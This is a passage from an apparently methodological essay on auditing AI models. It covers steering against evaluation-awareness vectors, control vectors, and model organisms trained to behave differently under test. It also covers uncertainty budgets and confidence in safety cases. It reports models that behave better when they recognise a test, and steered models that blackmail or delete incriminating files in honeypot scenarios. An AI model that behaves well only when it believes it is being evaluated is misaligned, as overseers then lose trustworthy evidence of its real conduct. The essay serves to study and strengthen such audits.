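As controls, the team steered with ten random autoencoder features of the same length as the ten chosen ones. The random features reduced mentions of a test less than the chosen ones did, and produced no misaligned actions on the honeypots. Anthropic treats this as evidence against the explanation that any strong enough steering causes misbehaviour.

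The evidence for any single vector is weak. By the formula in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, beating all ten controls gives p = 1/11, or about 0.09, and picking the strongest of 14 vectors after seeing the results weakens the evidence further. The evidence for the group is stronger. Suppose that four of the ten chosen features raised misbehaviour and none of the random ones did. If the labels made no difference, all four would be among the chosen features only about 4% of the time.

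These controls do not cover the four vectors derived from pairs of prompts, because those vectors had different lengths and came from a different procedure. One of them, "testing vs. conversation", produced the card's most striking honeypot transcript, in which the steered model deletes incriminating files. Vectors of equal length can also disturb the model by different amounts, as Luo and colleagues argue in proposing other kinds of control.

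Anthropic also can't rule out that a vector combines evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, in which case steering against it would suppress both. The team thinks this is unlikely because neither the prompts nor the feature labels refer to good or bad conduct. This reasoning relies on the labels, though, and a vector's effects often don't match its label.

### Later system cards

Anthropic repeated the experiment for Claude Opus 4.6. In a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the company reports that suppressing one vector, "testing vs. conversation", moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits and reduced mentions of a test. With this suppression, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did without steering, but less than Sonnet 4.5. The other vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects.

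The audits of Sonnet 4.5 singled out two vectors, but a different one mattered in Opus 4.6. An auditor who had carried over only the "fake or suspicious content" vector from the earlier model would probably have reported little or no effect. A vector that worked in one model is therefore worth trying in the next, alongside others.

In *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Yalvaçer describes how Anthropic also looked for unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos's activations and studied the effects of suppressing those representations. Suppression increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in recent earlier models. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness, not always spoken, and introduces more detailed measurements of it.

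The most recent card, for Mythos 5.2, includes a measure that does not depend on steering. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge model then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

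This figure can't replace a steering result. The card defines the measure causally, as awareness that "shape[s] a substantive choice", but a judge's reading of a transcript and its readouts is evidence of association. The figure also doesn't show whether the choices got better or worse. cheema similarly objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

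*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a simpler experiment on Fable 5.2, the related public model. The researcher took a honeypot task on which the model sometimes cheats and added one line to the prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7%, compared with a drop from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The researcher calls the result very tentative, and the line may work partly as a warning. But the test needs no access to activations, and an auditor could run it alongside steering, since a behaviour that depends on recognising tests should respond to both.

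### The GLM-5 replication

Outside researchers can't steer Anthropic's models because the company doesn't publish their weights. A team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, therefore repeated the method on the open-weight model GLM-5. These details come from Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the team's post.

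The team used a scenario from the Agentic Misalignment test suite that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail someone. The team steered at all layers at once and monitored scores on mathematics and tool use to check that the model still worked. It compared vectors meant to suppress evaluation awareness with controls built the same way from pairs of sentences unrelated to evaluation. One control came from "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and the same sentence with "top" in place of "bottom".

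The book vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as one of the vectors meant to suppress evaluation awareness. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically produced blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf produced none, and the model often said that it was in an evaluation. A stronger push could also reverse the effect of a weaker one. A single vector could make the model mention tests less often and also misbehave less in transcripts that didn't mention one, which is the opposite of the effect assumed in the suppression experiments.

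Smith says the team still believes Anthropic's experiments are probably detecting real evaluation gaming, meaning models behave better because they recognise a test. The team wants more work before anyone relies on the results, especially on why unrelated vectors have such effects. It also tried vectors that change what the model thinks is being tested, such as capability instead of safety. Early results suggest that these may work at least as well.

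The summary describes Anthropic's cards as using steering to argue that the models do not game evaluations, but the Sonnet 4.5 card concludes that awareness partly explains the good behaviour. If the summary's experimental details are right, they still affect how an auditor should use controls.

Control effects in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Suppose a vector meant to suppress awareness raises blackmail by 30 percentage points, and eight unrelated vectors change it by −20, −15, −5, 0, +5, +10, +25 and +35. The controls average about +4, so the intended vector's effect looks unusually large. But one of the eight had a larger effect, which gives p = 2/9, or 0.22. An auditor should therefore report the effect of each control separately.

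The results on GLM-5 don't necessarily conflict with the inactive controls in the Sonnet 4.5 card, which used random features rather than pairs of sentences and were tested in different scenarios. The starting rate of misbehaviour may also matter, because the same disturbance can have a large effect when that rate is near 50% and look harmless when the model almost never misbehaves. For example, adding 1 to the log-odds of misbehaviour would raise a rate of 50% to 73%, but would raise a rate of 1% to only 2.7%, a change that is hard to detect in 100 prompts.

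The replication undermines the attribution. If a vector about bookshelves can produce blackmail, then blackmail under an "awareness" vector doesn't show that the model had been holding back because it recognised a test. The blackmail still shows that modest changes to GLM-5's activations can lead it to blackmail someone. An auditor could report that as a finding about how robust the model's good behaviour is, without mentioning evaluation awareness.

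Other experiments raise the same doubt about what such vectors represent. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering GPT-OSS-20b with features for sycophancy increased evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features for scheming. The effect can depend on the scenario. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* used 270 prompt pairs to build a vector contrasting automated graders with human ones. In a Qwen model, steering towards automated grading made behaviour worse in scenarios about murder and corporate espionage, but slightly better in one about blackmail. A commenter on the post suggests that the model may associate the word "human" with aligned goals.

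There may be more than one kind of evaluation awareness. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes remarks that the user is testing the model's ability from remarks that the user is testing its limits. On a set of safety prompts, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it made the first kind of remark, depending on how the researchers steered it. A vector that replaced one kind with the other could change behaviour considerably without changing the total number of remarks.

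### Model organisms as reference cases

Nobody could check in these experiments whether the steered model behaved as it would in deployment, because nobody knew its deployment behaviour. A model organism can supply that missing reference. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a Nemotron model with 49 billion parameters to write Python type hints when under evaluation but not in deployment. Type hints are optional notes on what kind of data code handles, so the behaviour is harmless and easy to count.

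The training had two steps, intended to mimic how such behaviour could arise naturally. The first trained the model on documents saying that it uses type hints only in evaluations and treats a particular cue as a sign of evaluation. The second trained it to write type hints in evaluation settings. When Hua and colleagues steered against evaluation awareness, the model behaved as if it were deployed, even with the cue present. They had computed the steering vector from the original model, before either training step, so the vector can't have captured the planted habit.

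With a known answer, an auditor can express success as the share of the gap that steering closes:

recovery = (rate in tests − rate in tests when steered) / (rate in tests − rate in deployment)

Suppose an organism writes type hints in 80% of tests and 20% of deployment tasks, and steering lowers the rate in tests to 35%. Steering has then closed 45 of the 60 percentage points between the two rates, a recovery of 0.75. Steering could also reduce type hints by damaging the model, so the auditor should also steer on deployment tasks, where the rate should stay at 20%, and repeat both measurements with unrelated vectors.

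Using the 0.75 to correct another model's results would be a mistake. Metrologists call an artificial reference material, such as a manufactured serum for checking blood tests, *commutable* if measurement procedures respond to it as they do to real samples. Nobody has shown that model organisms are commutable with ordinary models, and there are reasons to doubt it. Hua and colleagues' organism has one habit tied to one known cue, whereas a model that became aware of tests during ordinary training may rely on many cues, and its response may involve much more than a coding style.

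Results also vary among model organisms. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one that outputs a known marker under evaluation. Telling this model in its system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker rate close to zero on every dataset. The best steering vector was less effective. Telling the model that it was deployed also had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. A vector built from a contrast between evaluation and deployment might have the same weakness.

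The effects also differ among ordinary models. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and injecting it reduced that behaviour. But *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the effect of test awareness on safety behaviour varied between reasoning models. The usable steering strength may also change with model size. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes small tests in which larger models had a narrower range of strengths that worked without causing damage.

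The closest available reference for an audit would probably be a model organism made from the audited model. The team would train in a harmless habit that appears only in tests, choose the vector and strength that best recover the deployment behaviour, and then apply both unchanged to the original model. If steering failed on the organism, seeing no change in the original would mean very little. If it succeeded, that would show that the intervention can reveal one behaviour of this type in a modified copy of the model. It wouldn't show that the intervention reveals every such behaviour, but it would establish more than any of the system-card experiments described above did.

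### Wording the finding

An audit finding based on steering should let the reader see how far the evidence extends. That requires at least the following:

1. The finding names the model snapshot and refers to each vector's validation record. It adds the layers and tokens steered, the strength, the scenarios, the scoring method and the number of transcripts excluded.
2. It reports every vector tried. If three out of 14 raised misbehaviour, the other 11 belong in the finding, because the disagreement may mean that the vectors represent different things.
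3. It reports each control vector separately, and at least some of the controls come from the same procedure as the intended vectors, such as unrelated pairs of prompts.
4. It gives evidence that recognition of the test fell, beyond fewer mentions of it.
5. It states how the same intervention performed on a model organism, or that nobody tried.

Applied to the honeypot experiment on Sonnet 4.5, these rules separate claims that are easy to run together.

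| Possible finding | Standing |
|---|---|
| Steering against some of 14 vectors raised misaligned actions from 0 to at most 8–9% of 100 honeypot prompts | Supported |
| The rise came from suppressing recognition of a test | Plausible; the controls did not include unrelated pairs of prompts |
| Without recognition of tests, the model would still misbehave less than Sonnet 4 | Uncertain; steering may have left some recognition in place |
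| The model will rarely misbehave in deployment | Not tested |

Most importantly, finding no change under steering is different from finding no hidden behaviour. On the financial-crimes scenarios, steering left misbehaviour at zero. The model may behave well there, which would fit the low rate of spoken awareness. But, as in the opening example, the model may have recognised the test, or the dose may have been too low. The result could also be due to chance, since even 100 prompts without misbehaviour are compatible with a true rate of about 3%. *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* also points out that a model that detects the steering could infer that someone is evaluating it.

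The auditor in that example could instead have written that subtracting one probe's direction, at a stated layer and strength, did not measurably change the refusal rate on a stated set of harmful requests, and that nobody checked whether the model still recognised the test.

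## An uncertainty budget for a measured rate

Most of the findings so far concern whether an effect exists. Auditors also report rates, such as the share of a model's conversations that contain a certain kind of request. Metrology's methods suit rates better than they suit any other result in the chain. An uncertainty budget for a rate shows how wrong the figure could be, given the limited data used to validate the probe, and which of those data matter most.

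### The law of propagation

The standard method comes from JCGM (2008), whose *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (the GUM) treats a result y as a function of inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, each with a standard uncertainty u(xᵢ). Its law of propagation is

u²(y) = Σ cᵢ² u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σ cᵢ cⱼ u(xᵢ) u(xⱼ) rᵢⱼ

The *sensitivity coefficient* cᵢ is the partial derivative ∂y/∂xᵢ, or how much y changes for a small change in xᵢ. The second sum, called the covariance term, runs over all pairs of inputs. In this term, rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the errors of two inputs, so the term is zero if all the errors are independent. In the chain of weights, every coefficient was 1 and every correlation was 0, which left a plain sum of squares. The law is a linear approximation, and it can be misleading when the result is close to a limit, such as a rate close to zero.

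The GUM classifies uncertainties by how the analyst evaluates them. A *Type A* evaluation applies statistics to repeated observations. A *Type B* evaluation uses anything else, such as a certificate, earlier data or expert judgement. For example, if an analyst knows only that a value lies within a distance *a* of some midpoint, the GUM treats every value in that range as equally likely and assigns a standard uncertainty of *a*/√3. Both types enter the law of propagation of uncertainty in the same way. Type B isn't necessarily less reliable, because a standard deviation estimated from ten observations is itself uncertain by 24%.

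Neither type corresponds to random or systematic error. JCGM points out that a random error in one measurement can become a systematic error in another that uses the first result as an input. A false-alarm rate measured on 500 examples has some random error, and that same error enters every rate a team calculates from it.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer wants to know what share of 10,000 conversations with its model include a request for help with a cyberattack. A probe flags 300 of them, so the flag rate q is 0.03. The developer has also tested the probe on 100 conversations with such a request and 500 without one. The probe flagged 80 of the 100, which gives a *sensitivity* (Se) of 0.80, and did not flag 490 of the 500, which gives a *specificity* (Sp) of 0.98. This sensitivity is unrelated to the sensitivity coefficients above.

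If p is the true rate, the flags consist of real requests that the probe caught and false alarms:

q = p × Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1) = 0.01 / 0.78 = 1.28%

The corrected rate is less than half the flag rate. Of the 300 flags, about 103 are real requests and 197 are false alarms.

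Let J be the denominator, 0.78. The three sensitivity coefficients are 1/J for the flag rate, −p/J for sensitivity and (1 − p)/J for specificity. Each input is a proportion x estimated from n cases, so its standard uncertainty is √(x(1 − x)/n), a Type A evaluation.

| Input | Value | Standard uncertainty (points) | Coefficient | Contribution (points) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
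| Flag rate | 3% | 0.17 | 1.28 | 0.22 | 7% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 4.00 | −0.016 | 0.07 | 1% |
| Specificity | 98% | 0.63 | 1.27 | 0.79 | 92% |
| Corrected rate | 1.28% | 0.82 | | | |

The team knows the specificity much more precisely than the sensitivity, but the specificity still accounts for almost all of the uncertainty because nearly all the conversations are negatives. If the specificity is wrong by one percentage point, the expected number of false alarms changes by about 99, a third of all the flags.

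### Where more data would help

Collecting ten times as many conversations, with the same flag rate, would reduce the uncertainty only from 0.82 to 0.80 points. Testing the probe on 2,000 known negatives instead of 500 would reduce it to 0.46.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to language models that grade other models' answers. It includes an approximate rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between positives and negatives. In this example the rule gives about ten negatives for each positive instead of five, but with 600 labels in total that lowers the uncertainty only to 0.79.

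They also compare the correction with having people label a random sample directly, which is much better here. Labelling 600 random conversations without the probe would give a standard uncertainty of √(0.0128 × 0.9872/600), or 0.46 percentage points. At a rate this low, a probe with equal sensitivity and specificity would need both to be about 0.988 to do as well with the same number of labels, even if it could scan unlimited conversations.

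A team can also combine the labels with the flags. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, study *prediction-powered inference*, which takes the flag rate and subtracts the average error found in a labelled random sample. A tuned version estimates the rate as

p = y + λ(q − q′)

where y is the share of positives among the labelled conversations, q′ is the flag rate among them, and q is the flag rate among the rest. The analyst chooses λ to make the variance as small as possible. Their formulas, with the figures from the example, give the following results.

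| Use of 600 labels | Standard uncertainty (points) |
|---|---|
| 100 known positives and 500 known negatives, Rogan–Gladen | 0.82 |
| Random conversations, Rogan–Gladen | 0.80 |
| Random conversations, prediction-powered inference | 0.63 |
| Random conversations, labels alone | 0.46 |
| Random conversations, tuned prediction-powered inference (λ ≈ 0.3) | 0.40 |

These figures are rough, because 600 random conversations would contain only about eight real requests. Random labelling may also be harder to arrange, since people have to read real users' conversations, whereas the team can write test cases itself. The Rogan–Gladen correction has another advantage for repeated measurements. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that it still works when the rate of positives differs between the validation data and the new data, as long as sensitivity and specificity don't change. Prediction-powered inference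 becomes biased in that case unless the team labels a new sample.

### When the estimate reaches zero

Specificity may well change, because real conversations are often longer than test cases and, as Kramár and colleagues found, length can defeat a probe. If the specificity on the 10,000 conversations is 0.97, then

p = (0.03 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.77 = 0

False alarms alone would produce 300 flags. At a specificity of 0.96, the formula gives an impossible rate of −1.3%. Even without any change in the data, the true specificity could be 0.97, which would produce an average of 15 false alarms in 500 tests, not far from the 10 that the team saw. The usual interval of two standard uncertainties on either side of the estimate, −0.4% to 2.9%, also includes impossible values.

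Published corrections have had the same problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrects a language model's judgements of whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, it estimated specificity from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

An antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, early in the Covid-19 pandemic closely resembles the invented example. Of the 3,330 people tested, 1.5% were positive. The test's validation data, from 401 known negatives and 197 known positives, put its false-positive rate at about 0.5%. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) concludes that a true rate of 0% was still plausible if the false-positive rate was high enough. It also concludes that lowering the false-positive rate by one point raises the estimate by about 1.3 points, almost the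 same coefficient as in the invented example. The paper favours a range of 0.4% to 1.8%, partly because common sense rules out zero infections in the county. An auditor measuring a rare kind of misbehaviour usually can't make that argument, since the true rate may be zero.

No correction can recover a true rate when the probe flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about an automated check on AI agents that flagged nothing in the main batch. In batches with some flags, the paper could estimate the correction only to an order of magnitude, because it had measured sensitivity per pattern of failure while the flags counted single turns of a conversation. Probes can cause a similar mismatch because they often score single tokens. If a probe raises a false alarm on one token in 10,000, independently each time, it will flag nearly 10% of harmless conversations that are 1,000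 tokens long. A team that reports a rate per conversation has to measure sensitivity and specificity per conversation too.

### Propagating whole distributions

JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a supplement to the GUM, replaces the linear approximation with a Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst draws a plausible value for each input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. NIST, the US measurement institute, also accepts the bootstrap, in which the analyst repeatedly resamples the original data with replacement.

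Suppose the analyst starts by treating every value of q, Se and Sp between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and then updates on the counts. The simulated values of p have a median of about 1.1%, the middle 95% of them lie between about −0.9% and 2.5%, and about 12% are negative. The interval formula that Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend gives 0% to 2.8% after truncation at zero. Both methods support the claim that the rate is below about 3% much better than the claim that it is close to 1.28%.

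Setting negative corrected rates to zero is common. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses an AI classifier to find similar pairs of review comments, does this whenever the flag rate is below the false-alarm rate. This is reasonable if readers also learn how often it happened in the simulation. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) instead restricts the rate to possible values from the start. With the Santa Clara data, the resulting distribution has a second peak at zero, which a single standard uncertainty can't represent.

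Simulated intervals can also be too narrow. Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020) warn in *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* that when a condition is rare, intervals from large-sample formulas and the ordinary bootstrap may miss the true rate more often than they should. For example, if a probe raised no false alarms in 500 tests, every bootstrap sample would also have none, and the specificity would appear to be exactly 1. The formula from Lee, Zeng and colleagues avoids this by adding one success and one failure to the count, which gives a specificity of 501/502 with a standard uncertainty of 0.2 percentage points.

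A simulation can also include steps that have no simple formula, such as training the probe. With stored activations, a team can afford to repeat the whole calculation thousands of times:

1. Resample the training conversations.
2. Replace each label with a draw from what the true label might be, given what the team knows about the labeller's errors. If the same labeller produced the training and test labels, use the same drawn error rates for both.
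3. Refit the probe and set its threshold by the original rule.
4. Resample the known positives and the known negatives, and measure sensitivity and specificity.
5. Resample the 10,000 conversations, count the refitted probe's flags, and calculate p.

If conversations come in related groups, such as several from one user, the team should resample whole groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does this by resampling the 82 papers under review rather than the 65,704 pairs of comments.

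The flags have to come from the same refitted probe as the error rates. If one refit has a specificity of 0.97 and the same sensitivity, it will flag about 399 conversations instead of 300, so the estimate stays at 1.28%. An analyst who changed the specificity but kept the original 300 flags would get an estimate of zero.

For a rate measured with one fixed probe, the team can leave out refitting because the validation sets already measure that probe's errors. Refitting is still a useful check. If estimates from different refits disagree by more than chance explains, the probes' error rates on real conversations probably differ from those on the validation sets.

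### Errors that several quantities share

Correlation between errors often matters little within a single estimate. In the example, even a perfect negative correlation between the errors in sensitivity and specificity would raise the uncertainty only from 0.82 to 0.89 points. The effect can be much larger when a team combines several estimates that depend on the same validation data.

JCGM illustrates this with ten resistors of 1,000 Ω each, all calibrated against the same standard, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 Ω. The total resistance of the ten in series has an uncertainty of 1 Ω. Treating the errors as independent would give 0.32 Ω, which is too low because any error in the standard affects all ten resistors in the same direction. Similarly, a developer might average ten weekly estimates, each based on 10,000 new conversations and the same validation sets. Treating the estimates as independent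 gives an uncertainty of 0.26 points instead of the correct 0.80.

Shared errors can also cancel. *Modelling Metrological Traceability* shows that a balance's fixed offset disappears when someone subtracts one weighing from another. A probe behaves like a balance with an offset of 1 − Sp and a gain of J, because q = Jp + (1 − Sp). Suppose the same probe flags 450 of 10,000 conversations with a second model. The corrected rates then differ by

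(0.045 − 0.030) / 0.78 = 1.92 points

Treating the two estimates as independent gives this difference an uncertainty of 1.18 points, which makes the difference unconvincing. If both models share the same sensitivity and specificity, the uncertainty is 0.36 points and the difference is clear. The ratio of the two rates is a much worse choice than the difference, because dividing cancels the gain but leaves the offset. The ratio is 2.5 at a specificity of 0.98, but at 0.97 the lower rate is zero and the ratio is undefined.

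The person making the comparison needs the separate contributions to find out which errors cancel, and could not calculate the 0.36 from the two totals alone. For this reason, *Modelling Metrological Traceability* recommends passing the full set of uncertainty components from one stage to the next, not just their total.

The smaller uncertainty depends entirely on the probe working equally well on both models. If the specificity on the second model is 0.965, the difference almost disappears. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a test in which this assumption failed badly. A language model judged two other models' answers to biology questions, and its J was 0.38 for the first model but only 0.09 for the second. The second model was actually 4.8 points more accurate. The Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind (95% interval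 19 to 49), while the uncorrected judgements put it about 13 points behind, so the correction increased the error.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models, both with intervals. But the corrected comparison can still be wrong when the interval for the difference includes zero. This happened on mathematics questions, where the corrected comparison showed a clear gap between two almost equally accurate models. Using a probe to compare a model with and without steering carries the same risk, so the team would need to measure the probe's error rates separately on steered conversations.

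Labels can introduce a shared error that doesn't show up as a correlation between the measured inputs. Suppose one language model labelled both the training and the test conversations and wrongly counted exercises from legal hacking competitions as cyberattack requests, and the probe learned the same mistake. If 100 of the 10,000 conversations are such exercises, and the probe flags them as often as real requests, the true rate is 0.28%. The estimate is still 1.28%, with the same calculated uncertainty of 0.82 points, and resampling doesn't reveal the error. Correct human labels on a test set with the same proportion of exercises would have given a specificity of about 0.972, which leads to the right rate.

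People who check a labeller's answers need to label the examples without seeing those answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that displaying the AI judge's verdict on its labelling form biases the human labels towards that verdict.

JCGM recommends treating a shared influence as a separate input. Suppose an independent check shows that the labeller wrongly counts between 0% and 0.5% of all conversations as requests, and that the probe has learned the same mistake. The range has a midpoint of 0.25 points and a half-width of 0.25 points, so the Type B uncertainty is 0.25/√3, or 0.14 points. The team subtracts the midpoint, which lowers the estimate to 1.03%. This correction matters more than the added uncertainty, which raises the combined uncertainty only from 0.82 to 0.84 points.

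### What the budget can hold and what it can only list

| Source of error | Treatment | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the flag count and validation sets | Type A entry | 0.82 points |
| Choice of training sample | Spread across refits, if the claim covers more than one fixed probe | Not measured |
| Known labelling error | Correction and Type B entry | −0.25 points, with an uncertainty of 0.14 |
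| Change in specificity within measured limits | Type B entry | 0.73 points for 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Kinds of conversation that nobody has tested | List only | No value |
| Probe and labels that track a different concept | List only | No value |

A team can sometimes move an item from the list into the budget by measuring it. For instance, it could label negatives from several groups of users and find that specificity varies between 0.97 and 0.99. Treating every value in that range as equally likely adds a component of 0.73 points, which raises the combined uncertainty from 0.82 to 1.10 points. Part of that variation may be sampling error that the budget already includes, and JCGM warns against counting the same component twice.

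Without such measurements, any range would be a guess, and entering it would make the budget look complete when it isn't. JCGM notes that an unrecognised systematic effect can't be included in the evaluation but still contributes to the error. If the team recognises an effect but can't measure it, they should name the effect next to the result.

A wrongly named concept is different because its effect can't be measured in percentage points. The 1.28% estimates how often the labeller would find a cyberattack request. A later reader might take it as the share of users with malicious intent, and the uncertainty of 0.82 points doesn't cover that change of meaning. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, describe this as a general risk when one part of a system passes a measure of uncertainty to another, because what the number refers to can change while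 the number stays the same. Whether the name fits is a true-or-false question, so doubt about it should be expressed as a probability instead of a wider interval.

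## Using an interpretability finding in a safety case

A safety case consists largely of claims that are true or false, which don't combine the way errors in quantities do in an uncertainty budget. Weighing errors of +1 mg and −1 mg can cancel, but even a perfectly accurate probe can't make up for a steering experiment that left the model's recognition of a test intact. A developer who wants to cite the experiment has to combine probabilities instead of standard deviations, and has to know which claim the combined probability refers to.

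### Assurance 2.0

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's general method for safety cases, to part of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

In this method, the developer first builds a positive case, in which evidence supports the top claim through logically valid steps. Reviewers then look for *defeaters*, specific reasons to doubt a claim or a step, and the developer tries to answer them. Finally, someone judges whether the remaining doubts are small enough for release.

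To make a step in the argument valid, the developer usually has to write down an assumption that would otherwise go unstated. In Barrett and colleagues' example, one hypothetical claim is that the developer could detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three subclaims cover the activities this involves, but they support the seven-day limit only if each activity starts as soon as the previous one ends. The argument therefore includes this condition as a separate claim, which reviewers can challenge.

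Interpretability findings will often enter a safety case through *substitution*, which turns a claim about something measured into a claim about something useful. In the opening example, the measured claim is that the model refused as often with the direction subtracted, and the useful claim is that the refusals do not depend on recognising a test. The safety case should state the assumption that connects them, which is that subtracting the direction stops the model from recognising a test.

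Evidence rarely makes a claim certain. In Assurance 2.0, the developer treats a claim as true once the evidence for it is weighty enough. Some doubt remains, and the method has two rules for combining it. If the developer has confidence pᵢ in component i, the *product* rule gives

P(all hold) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

and the *sum of doubts* gives

P(all hold) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

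The product of the confidences is correct if the components are independent, or if each confidence is conditional on the earlier components holding. The sum of the doubts is an upper bound on the chance that at least one component fails, even if neither condition is met.

Barrett and colleagues tried both rules, multiplying confidences and adding doubts, on a fragment with seven components. For 95% confidence overall, each component needed about 99.3%. Multiplying gives 0.993⁷, or 95.2% confidence, and adding seven doubts of 0.7% gives 4.9% doubt, or 95.1% confidence. The rules nearly agree because such small doubts would rarely coincide. If doubts are added, an argument with 70 components would need about 99.93% confidence in each.

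They think it would be very hard to justify such figures for single claims, especially claims about future events. They consider it an open question whether any practical method could reach the confidence needed for catastrophic harms. They caution that their result applies to independent components that all have to be true, and that several lines of support for the same claim might give higher confidence. Current interpretability evidence is far from these figures. A single link with a confidence of 0.70 leaves a doubt of 0.30, which is six times the 0.05 allowed for the whole argument at 95%.

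### A four-link argument

Suppose a team has filled some of the gaps in the opening example. It subtracts the direction, finds no measurable fall in refusals, and wants to argue that the model will refuse at least 95% of clearly harmful requests in the three months after release. The argument has four links, each with a confidence invented for this example.

| Link | Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
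| Reading | The probe separates test prompts from ordinary ones on new data | 0.95 |
| Meaning | It does so by reading recognition of a test, not layout or length | 0.90 |
| Removal | Subtracting the direction removed nearly all of that recognition | 0.70 |
| Carry-over | Use after release is similar enough to the experiment | 0.80 |

The probability that all four links hold is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.80, or about 0.48, if the links are independent or if each figure is conditional on the links above it holding.

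The team needs to be clear about what each figure measures. If the meaning link is false because the direction represents layout, subtracting it probably wouldn't remove recognition. If the 0.70 is the team's overall confidence in removal, it already includes this doubt, and multiplying it by the probability of the meaning link counts the doubt twice. In the extreme case, removal can succeed only if reading and meaning both hold. The three links together then have a probability of 0.70, and including an independent carry-over link brings the total to 0.56.

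If the team knows its confidence in each of the four links but not how the links depend on each other, it can give only a range for the probability that all four hold. The links' chances of failing add up to 0.65, so the probability is at least 0.35, and it is exactly 0.35 if no two links can fail together. It is at most 0.70, the confidence in removal, the weakest link, and it is that high if the other links fail only when removal fails.

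None of these figures is the probability of the conclusion. The model may go on refusing harmful requests simply because its training taught it to, even if the experiment removed nothing. Suppose the conclusion has a 98% chance of being true when all four links hold and a 60% chance otherwise. Its probability is then

0.48 × 0.98 + 0.52 × 0.60 = 0.78

If the links' joint probability could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.70, the same calculation gives 0.73 to 0.87.

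Cases where the argument fails contribute 0.31 of the 0.78. Cutting the 60% to 30% would lower the conclusion's probability to 0.63, while increasing the confidence in removal from 0.70 to 0.90 would raise it only to 0.83. The result therefore depends heavily on how likely the conclusion would be without the argument, which these interpretability experiments don't measure. The developer should state that figure and the evidence for it.

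The 0.78 also doesn't measure how much the interpretability work contributed. Barrett and colleagues, following Bloomfield and Rushby, compare confidence in a claim before and after considering the evidence. If ordinary behavioural tests had already justified a confidence of 0.75, the whole chain would have added three percentage points.

A second experiment adds most when it differs from the first. Given a first result E₁, a second result E₂ multiplies the confidence in claim C by

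P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

Suppose the team has 0.80 confidence in a claim, and a second experiment would succeed 95% of the time if the claim were true. If this experiment reuses the first experiment's labels and direction, it might succeed 90% of the time even if the claim were false, and a success would raise the confidence only to 0.81. If the second experiment would instead succeed only 30% of the time were the claim false, a success would raise the confidence to 0.93.

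Shared causes of failure reduce the value of separate lines of support. If two arguments each hold with probability 0.70 and either is enough, at least one holds with probability 0.91 if they are independent, but only 0.70 if they always fail together. In a chain where every link must hold, shared causes of failure instead raise the joint probability, which for two such links is 0.49 if they are independent and 0.70 if they always fail together. A team that finds a mistake common to two experiments therefore needs to know how the argument uses them before it can adjust the overall probability.

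### Subjective logic

A confidence of 0.50 may mean that tests gave evenly mixed results or that nobody ran any. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use *subjective logic* to distinguish the two. An *opinion* on a claim consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1, and a base rate a, which is the probability before any evidence. Given r favourable cases and s unfavourable ones, the usual formulas are

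b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2)

and the corresponding probability is b + au.

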